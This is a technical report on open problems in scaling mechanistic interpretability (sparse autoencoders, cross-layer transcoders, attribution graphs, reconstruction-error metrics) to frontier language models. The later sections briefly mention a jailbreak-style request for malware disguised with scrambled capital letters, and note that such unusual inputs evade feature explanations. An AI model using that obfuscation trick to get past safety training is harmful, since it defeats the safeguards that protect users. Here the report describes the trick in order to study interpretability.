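# Open problems in scaling mechanistic interpretability to frontier models

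## What does it take to explain a language model's computation, and why does size matter?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the parts of its computation and working out how they interact. It mainly studies large language models, which are networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers design the training procedure but do not write the rules the model ends up following. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without knowing why it gives the answers it does.

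Testing a model from the outside closes only part of that gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can give the same answers on every test and still compute them in very different ways, one robust and one brittle. Interpretability researchers therefore look inside the model, but their methods work best on small models and short prompts. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are very large, and people increasingly use them on very long inputs.

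### How a language model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth. Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and picks a likely one. To write a longer answer, it appends that token and repeats the process.

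A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token (the attention pattern) and brings over information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward block, which most papers call the MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the values of thousands of neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The intermediate numbers the model computes for an input are its activations. They change with every input, while the model's learned weights stay fixed after training.

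Some of the newest models depart from this textbook design. One is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with public weights in July 2026. Kimi K3 has attention residuals, which Raschka describes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* as connections across layers, weighted by attention scores. The methods described below were developed on models with a plain running sum, and a design like K3's makes it harder to track what each layer has read.

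### Features and superposition

Individual neurons are usually poor units for explaining a language model's computation, although they seem the natural choice. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Knowing that it is active reveals little about what the model is computing.

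Interpretability researchers now mostly study features rather than individual neurons. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents one recognisable property of the input or the computation, such as "this text is in French". A direction can involve many neurons, so a feature need not correspond to any single one.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In the smallest case, a model stores two features in one number, the first as a positive value and the second as a negative value. A decoder that keeps only the positive part recovers the first feature, and one that flips the sign before doing so recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi,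 Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the two features become rarer, a decoder with such a cut-off recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Interference, the contamination of one feature's reading by another, stays tolerable because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs.

Superposition is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still found polysemantic neurons.

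### The sparse autoencoder

If features overlap, someone has to pull them apart. The standard tool is a dictionary: a second, simpler model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a long list. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs the activations at one place in the model. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ goes through an encoder, which gives each feature $i$ a strength:

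$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative value by zero, so that most features stay switched off. A decoder then adds up the active features, each multiplied by its own learned direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

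Training lowers the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. (The length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ is there to stop the SAE from evading the penalty with tiny strengths and very long directions.)

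A toy example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. The activations have two dimensions, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Each encoder vector equals its feature's direction, with $b_i = -0.5$ and $\mathbf{b} = 0$. For $\mathbf{x} = (3, 0.4)$, feature 1 has a strength of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Features 2 and 3 come out negative, so the encoder sets them to zero. The reconstruction is (2.5, 0) and the squared error is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. With $\lambda = 1$ the loss is 0.41 + 2.5 = 2.91. Setting the three $b_i$ to zero would make the reconstruction perfect, with feature 1 at 3 and feature 2 at 0.4, but the loss would rise to 3.4. Training at this $\lambda$ therefore favours the sparser description. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it favours the perfect reconstruction, which has a loss of 0.34 against 0.66 for the sparser one. Some of the reconstruction error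 in a real SAE likewise comes from the sparsity penalty, and how much depends on the $\lambda$ the researcher chooses.

The same toy example shows why the model's own features have to be sparse. If features 1 and 3 are both present, at strengths 3 and 2, the activation is (1.8, −1.6). The encoder then returns 1.3 for feature 1 and zero for feature 3, so its description omits a feature that is present.

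Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained one with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the AI company Anthropic, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, then changing its strength to see how the output changes. The best-known feature from that dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

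### From features to circuits

An SAE describes what a model represents at one place, but not how the model computed that representation. Neuronpedia, an open platform for interpretability research, gives this limit as the reason for going on to study attributions between features. The main difficulty is the feed-forward block. Its output depends on thousands of neurons through a nonlinear function, so there is no simple way to express how a feature before the block affects a feature after it.

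A transcoder imitates the block by taking its input and predicting its output as a sparse sum of features. When the transcoder replaces the block, researchers can directly compute one feature's effect on a later feature as a product of weights. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), researchers trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters (individual weights) and used them to trace circuits, which are sets of connected features that together carry out a task.

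Later work at Anthropic extended this. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{a}^{k}$ holds the feature strengths at layer $k$, the CLT's prediction for the feed-forward output of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{k}$$

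where $W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}$ is the matrix that carries features of layer $k$ to layer $\ell$. The purpose is shorter circuits. When a model amplifies the same property over ten consecutive layers, ten separate transcoders may each need a feature for it, and a CLT can represent it with one. Per-layer transcoders remain in use all the same: the experiments in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) rely on them for the Qwen-3 family, with 163,840 features each.

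Replacing all of a model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), while leaving attention alone, gives a replacement model that predicts the same next token as the original only part of the time. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which adds back whatever the CLT got wrong on that prompt and holds the attention patterns fixed. These corrections make its output match the original's exactly, but the two models could still reach that output by different mechanisms. To test this, the researchers alter features in the original model and check whether the effects match those in the local replacement model.

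The researchers use the local replacement model to build an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the reconstruction errors. Each edge's value is the strength of its source multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target, and a feature's incoming edges add up to its input. In one example, the 18-layer model they studied completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for the word to features that promote its first letter in the right position, and then to a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it contributes through the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and so cannot explain.

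### What grows with size

Bricken and colleagues studied a model with one layer and 512 neurons. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has 61 layers and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide, according to *Kimi-K2-Instruct Vindex*, a third-party analysis of its weights. Width matters because the volume of the space that activations can occupy grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Nobody can search such a space point by point, so researchers want to split it into parts that they can understand one at a time. Depth matters because a replacement model passes its imperfect output from one layer to the next, and Ameisen and colleagues note that the errors can compound.

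Nobody, including the developer, can count the concepts a model encodes. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, wrote in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) that large models encode more concepts and finer distinctions, so a useful SAE for a trillion-parameter model needs activations from billions of tokens, compared with tens of millions for a small one. Larger dictionaries also draw finer distinctions. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to popular tourist attractions in general in their one-million-feature dictionary, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature in their 34-million-feature dictionary.

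Longer inputs produce larger graphs because each token position has its own set of active features. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per position and graphs that can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists a context window (maximum input length) of a million tokens. At a hundred features per position, an input that long would have about a hundred million active features, plus the edges between them.

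Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which splits feed-forward blocks into many parallel blocks, called experts, and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. Kimi K2 uses 8 of 384 experts per token, so only 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active at a time, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts and activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. There are about ten quadrillion ways to choose 8 of 384 experts in a single layer, and a transcoder that replaces the layer has to imitate whichever combination the router picks.

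All these numbers are available because Moonshot published its weights. Developers of closed models usually announce the context window, which customers need to know, but not the width, depth, parameter count or expert layout. Templeton and colleagues did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of their plots, for what they called safety and competitive reasons. People outside Anthropic can work out that Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary had 256 features for every neuron, but they can't do the same calculation for the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, or judge how much of the model such a dictionary could plausibly cover.

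The largest models studied have grown quickly. In October 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that SAEs would work beyond Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. By May 2024 Templeton and colleagues had applied them to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers have also trained them on OpenAI's GPT-4. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues reported CLTs of up to 30 million features for another Anthropic production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and in 2026 the company trained one on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion. The depth of analysis has not kept up with model size. The Kimi dictionary covers a single layer, and Goodfire's post shows example features and steering (changing the model's behaviour by turning features up or down) but does not report how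 well the dictionary reconstructs the activations. CLTs and attribution graphs address the computation itself, but the production model they were applied to, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is one that Anthropic sells as a small model.

### Two aims, and two lists of open problems

How much these obstacles matter depends on what an explanation is for. Some researchers want a complete causal account of a model's computation and accept that it will take substantial resources. Others want an account good enough for a particular job, such as detecting a kind of behaviour or removing a piece of knowledge, and do not mind if the rest of the model stays opaque. Barez and colleagues call these orientations ambitious and pragmatic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its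 behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition covers both orientations, since predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs requires a nearly complete account, while a practical goal may require understanding only a single feature.

The choice matters for safety. A researcher can show that a model represents a concept by finding it once, but showing that the model has no hidden capability or intention requires knowing that the explanation leaves out nothing relevant. Incomplete explanations are therefore least useful for verifying that a capability is absent. Barez and colleagues list this among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

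These two publications are the closest the field has to its own lists of obstacles. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled the one by Sharkey and colleagues in January 2025 for the funder Schmidt Sciences. It draws on the views of 29 authors at laboratories, universities and non-profits. It divides reverse engineering into breaking a network into components, describing what each component does and checking the description, and it identifies open problems in every step. It concludes that current methods for the first step lack solid theoretical foundations. Other chapters cover applications and the social side of the field, including how results might inform AI policy.

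The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, which covers methods up to mid-2026, is broader and more sceptical about the purpose of interpretability. They ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and consider the usual assumption that it does largely untested. Among the limits they describe, incompleteness and poor scaling are the most relevant to frontier models. A researcher who has found one computation behind a behaviour often cannot tell whether others contribute to it. Most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviours that matter in practice unfold over many. Barez and colleagues consider these open challenges rather than fundamental barriers because research on each is under way, so their judgement is a forecast.

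## How much of a model's computation do present methods explain?

Researchers have at least seven ways of answering this question, and the same dictionary can score well on one and badly on another. Some measure how closely a dictionary's output matches the model's activations. Others compare the predictions of a model that runs on the dictionary's output with those of the original, or measure how much of an attribution graph consists of features rather than errors. The least formal is how often researchers feel they have learned something from a graph.

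### Variance explained

The most common yardstick compares a dictionary's errors with those of a crude alternative, which is to predict the average activation every time. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the activation that the dictionary should reproduce, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ its attempt and $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ the average activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{y}-\bar{\mathbf{y}}\|^2}$$

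where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many tokens. Variance explained is 1 − FVU. A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0, and one that does no better than the crude alternative has an FVU of 1.

Variance explained weights errors only by their size. If the model's choice of next word depends on a small component of the activation, a dictionary can miss that component with almost no drop in variance explained.

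An average over layers can also mislead by hiding large differences between them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. With ten active features allowed in every layer, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was between 5% and 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. The average was 27.64%.

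Reconstructing a model's activations perfectly does not guarantee an explanation of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide dictionary could reproduce every activation with one active feature, by having a separate feature for each possible activation. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table, and we would learn nothing about the model from it.

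### Loss recovered, and the case of GPT-4

A second approach ignores the size of the errors and measures the damage they do. Researchers run the model, replace the activations at one place with the dictionary's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They then measure the model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. To turn this loss into a percentage, they compare it with the loss after setting the same activations to zero:

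$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{dictionary}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but even a poor autoencoder gets a high percentage on this measure. The baseline, $L_{\text{zero}}$, is the loss when the residual stream at that layer is set to zero, and it is very high because this removes everything the earlier layers have computed.

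"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" proposes a different measure, the pretraining compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the original model running on the dictionary's reconstruction of its activations. For GPT-4, this was 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4 itself.

A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 when the activations are set to zero. A dictionary that recovers 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18. The remaining 0.18 is small compared with 10, but language models improve slowly as developers add compute, so going from 2.18 to 2.0 could easily take ten times as much. The percentage also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were a milder intervention that raised the loss only to 4.0, the same dictionary would recover only 91%.

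Stating the loss as compute is less misleading, but it is still an average. GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place has the same mean loss as some smaller model, but the two may fail on quite different tokens, and the figure does not show which abilities were lost. The conversion also requires similar models of different sizes for comparison, which Gao and colleagues had for GPT-4 but outsiders usually lack. The 10% figure comes from a substitution at one layer, with all other layers running as usual, on passages of only 64 tokens.

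### Replacing every feed-forward block

Ameisen and colleagues later tried a harder substitution, replacing all of a model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). They measured how often the replacement model and the original gave the same most likely next token. With a 10-million-feature CLT, their largest for the 18-layer research model, the two agreed on 50% of test prompts.

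Ameisen and colleagues drew prompts at random from an open dataset of the kind of text used in pretraining, and kept only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. This removed easy tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, so agreement would probably be higher on unfiltered text. The test is also all or nothing, since one bad error in any layer can change the top token.

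The test is lenient in another respect. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the small part of a model's computation that suffices for a given prediction. The sparser parts mostly captured shallow statistics, such as how common a token is, and a small core in the early layers gave a rough prediction that later layers refined. A replacement model could therefore agree with the original on some prompts by reproducing only the rough prediction, without the refinement.

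### Replacement score and completeness score

The match rate says nothing about which parts of a computation the features cover. For that, Ameisen and colleagues use two scores that they compute from an attribution graph. Both start from the graph's edges. Let $A_{v,u}$ be the direct effect of node $u$ on node $v$. Taking absolute values and dividing by the total gives each source's share of a node's input:

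$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}$$

Imagine a walk that starts at the output and goes backwards through the graph, choosing each edge with a probability equal to its share. Features have inputs, so the walk continues when it reaches one. Prompt tokens and error nodes have none, so it ends there. The matrix $B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots$ adds up paths of every length, and its entry $B_{t,v}$ is the probability that a walk from the output $t$ passes through node $v$. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a prompt token:

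$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{t,e}$$

It is the share of influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. If $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

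where the sums run over the features and the output, and the output itself has a weight of one.

Completeness is usually much higher than the share of influence that passes through features at every step, because errors accumulate along a path. If features account for 90% of the influence at each of five steps, completeness is 90%, but the share that passes through features at all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

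The November 2026 study by Zhuo and colleagues found almost the same result. They compared four ways of deciding which features of a CLT may be active. All four CLTs had 32,768 features per layer, about 1.2 million in total, and were trained on 3.2 billion tokens.

- JumpReLU, the usual choice, turns a feature on when its strength passes a learned threshold, and a penalty during training keeps the number of active features down.
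- Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in each layer.
- Cross-Layer BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of training tokens, and uses fixed thresholds afterwards.
- Cross-Layer TopK, the new method, ranks the features of all 36 layers together and keeps the strongest 360 for each token.

| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
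|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The new method scores best on every quality measure in the table because it assigns more of its features to the middle layers, where reconstruction is hardest. The measures track each other only loosely. For example, JumpReLU has by far the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths to take.

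The scores are averages over 100 prompts, reported without margins of error, so the differences in completeness should not carry much weight. Zhuo and colleagues also selected the prompts, keeping only those where the model predicted the correct next token without being nearly certain of it, and where that token was rare and had not appeared earlier in the prompt. The last condition excludes cases where the model copies a word from its input. Those cases depend heavily on attention, which attribution graphs explain badly.

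How far apart the two scores are depends on the length of the paths. It follows from the definitions that

$$1 - \text{replacement} = N \times (1 - \text{completeness})$$

where $N$ is the average number of steps the backward walk takes before it ends. For Cross-Layer TopK, $N$ is about 0.383 / 0.098 = 3.9, allowing for the fact that the scores are averages over prompts. (In the five-step example it is 4.1, because some walks end early at an error.) One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs shows the same effect. They built it twice for the same prompt, once with a CLT and once with a separate transcoder for each layer. Completeness barely changed, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement score fell from 0.61 to 0.37. By the formula, the walk takes about two steps in the first graph and nearly three in the second.

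Long paths therefore need very accurate steps. To reach a replacement score of 0.9 over five steps, features would have to account for about 98% of the influence at each one, so the error per step would have to fall from 10% to 2%. Larger dictionaries reduce reconstruction error only slowly. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, doubling the number of features lowered the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 11%. Halving it would take a dictionary roughly 76 times as large, if the trend held that far beyond the sizes they tested.

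Reported scores are higher for smaller models, although differences in prompts and dictionaries rule out a direct comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 70% to 80% of variance explained. Draye, Palit and colleagues also tried training a CLT to optimize the replacement score instead of reconstruction, but the results were unstable and noisy.

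Neither score measures human understanding, because a feature counts as explained influence whether or not anyone can say what it responds to. The usual checks on features may not show whether people understand them either. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well on several of these checks as fully trained ones.

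Both scores leave out influence that works by changing where the model attends, and do not count it as error, because the graph takes the attention patterns as given. The scores above also mostly describe whole graphs, which are too big to read. Researchers prune them first, and the pruned graph explains less. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes that their default settings produce.

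### Why an exact match can explain so little

A local replacement model matches the original model's output on its prompt by construction. Suppose a feed-forward block outputs (5, 2) on some token and the cross-layer transcoder predicts (4, 0). The local replacement model adds the missing (1, 2) as a constant. The match would be exact even if the transcoder had no features and predicted (0, 0), because the constant would then be (5, 2). The match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything.

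In the graph, these constants are the error nodes. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher cannot trace an influence back past them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. The local replacement model reproduces the refusal perfectly, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the features connected with refusing.

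Altering features in the original model is a better test. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, their responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

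### How often researchers learn something

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is hard to quantify, and that even the successful cases show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

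The share of prompts that researchers could explain to their own satisfaction is the only one of these measures that depends on whether a person understood anything. It is also the least controlled, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. Another group might get a different share, and so might the same group with prompts from ordinary customers. The published case studies come from the quarter of prompts that were successfully explained, so a reader who judges the method by them will overrate it.

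The unexplained computation also makes negative results hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for a candidate rhyme were active before it started the second line in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, the graphs cannot show whether the model did not plan ahead or the CLT has no feature for the word it planned.

### Which figures exist for frontier models

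Gao and colleagues reported loss recovered and its compute equivalent for one layer of GPT-4. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues reported a reconstruction error of 21.7% with 235 active features per token, and Lindsey and colleagues reported the share of prompts on which their method gave insight. The cross-layer transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model had a third as many features as Haiku's, but its error was 11.5% with 88 active features per token. More of the larger model was thus left unexplained, despite its larger dictionary.

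The other results come from smaller models. The 50% match rate is for the 18-layer research model, and the average replacement and completeness scores quoted above are for open models of up to about 8 billion parameters. None of these figures measures what happens to a frontier model when dictionaries replace all its feed-forward blocks, although that test comes closest to measuring how much of the computation researchers can account for. Claude 3.5 Haiku itself dates from October 2024.

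Outsiders can't supply the missing numbers for closed models, because all of these measures, including the share of prompts with a satisfying graph, require access to the model's activations, which the developers have. Replacement and completeness scores require only an attribution graph's edges, and Anthropic's researchers had already built such graphs for Haiku.

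## What is in the part that dictionaries fail to reconstruct?

Subtracting a dictionary's output from the activation it should reproduce leaves a vector, not just a percentage:

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

The reconstruction error is a vector with as many dimensions as the activation, and it changes with every token. Its direction matters as well as its length. A researcher could treat errors in random directions as noise and trust the features, but if the errors point in directions that later layers use, the features leave out part of the computation.

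### Errors compared with random changes

One test is to replace an activation with its reconstruction, then with a random point equally far from the original, and compare how much each replacement changes the model's next-token probabilities. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the reconstruction changed them 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. This suggested that the errors are systematic, and that making them smaller might not make the reconstruction more faithful.

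Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that comparing SAE errors with purely random directions is unfair, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others and purely random directions don't reflect this. As a baseline, they instead generated pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moved the activation along the difference between the two. At layer 6, where they ran most of their experiments, these moves disturbed the output about as much as the SAE's error did, but the match varied considerably at other layers. So the errors do harm the output, but not unusually for their size.

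*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the usual data need more active features and often have a larger reconstruction error. Averages over ordinary text may therefore understate the error on such inputs, including many attempts to get around a model's safety training. The malware request in scrambled capitals fits this pattern, since almost all the nodes on the scrambled words in its graph were error nodes.

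### The predictable part and the rest

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 329 SAEs for three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked how much of the error a linear map could predict from the activation alone. Using 150,000 activations, they fitted the matrix $B$ that brings $B\mathbf{x}$ closest to $\mathbf{e}$, then tested it on another 97,000. This splits each activation into three parts:

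$$\mathbf{x} = \underbrace{\hat{\mathbf{x}}}_{\text{features}} + \underbrace{B\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Suppose that a dictionary reconstructs the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation exactly but has no feature for the second. Its error is $(0, x_2)$, which a linear map predicts perfectly by keeping the second coordinate and erasing the first. A large linear part in the error therefore suggests that the dictionary mostly misses whole directions. The toy dictionary from the first section of this report also makes nonlinear errors. For positive activations, its error in the first coordinate equals $x_1$ up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 above that, so no linear map can reproduce it.

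In the real models, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Engels and colleagues also found that a small SAE's error on each token, multiplied by a constant, predicts a larger SAE's error well, so the tokens that a small dictionary reconstructs poorly are mostly hard for a large one too.

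They then compared dictionaries of different sizes with about the same number of active features. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, larger dictionaries had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude in size. If that trend continues, total error will level off at a floor somewhat above the nonlinear error, because some linear error also seems to remain at any size. The previous section's estimate that halving the error takes a dictionary 76 times as large assumed no floor. With a floor, it would take an even larger dictionary, and some error levels would be out of reach at any size.

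This floor is an extrapolation, and it holds only for a fixed number of active features. Allowing more active features lowers the nonlinear error but makes the description of each activation longer. In other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were too few SAEs to be sure.

To test whether the two kinds of error differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for nonlinear error, and its features were about five percentage points more interpretable. These modest gaps suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but they don't show that it contains none. Both kinds of error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so nonlinear error also matters to the model.

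### Features too rare to learn

One explanation for the missing directions is that they belong to features too rare for the dictionary to have learned. A dictionary with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about individual street intersections. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, suggested in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that features too rare to find might be the vast majority, and called them a possible "dark matter" of neural networks. Engels and colleagues use the same phrase for all unexplained variance, whatever its cause.

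If the error comes from rare features, it should keep falling as dictionaries grow and capture rarer ones. Linear error falls, at least in part, but nonlinear error in the middle layers does not, so rarity seems to explain only some of the error. Average error is also a poor way to detect very rare features, because a feature that appears on one token in a billion adds almost nothing to the average, even if it decides the output on that token.

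### Features that are not single directions

Some features may be curves or surfaces, called feature manifolds, rather than single directions. Engels found circular representations in the open models Mistral and Llama. Olah suggests that if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, it would be more natural to treat the days as one continuous feature than as seven separate ones. An SAE can only approximate a manifold by covering it with many directions, each active on a small part of it.

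This may also leave less room in the dictionary for everything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as dividing $N$ dictionary entries among the model's features. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature appears with probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ entries is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, the loss on a manifold keeps falling slowly as it gets more entries.

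If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of different features in the dictionary grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

because the lowest loss comes from covering common manifolds ever more finely instead of adding rarer features. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary 100 times as large would contain only about 29 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold, with $\beta$ far below $\alpha$. A dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, and the manifold took up nearly all the other entries.

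Nobody knows whether this happens in real models, because their values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown. On artificial data, the result depended on the shape of the manifold. When all points lay on a circle, SAEs could use dozens of entries before the loss stopped improving. When the distance from the centre also varied, extra entries stopped helping early. Olah expects that kind of variation in real models, since a feature can be present at different strengths, and in that case manifolds may not be much of a problem. A finely covered manifold should produce entries with nearly parallel directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for these in SAEs for language and vision models and found some differences between them, but the results were inconclusive.

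### Signals that are always on

Dictionaries are built on the assumption that only a few features are present at a time. Gao and colleagues needed a constant error term to describe how their SAEs improved with size, and they suggested that activations might also contain denser components, such as random noise. No short list of features can describe those components, so they would leave some error at any dictionary size.

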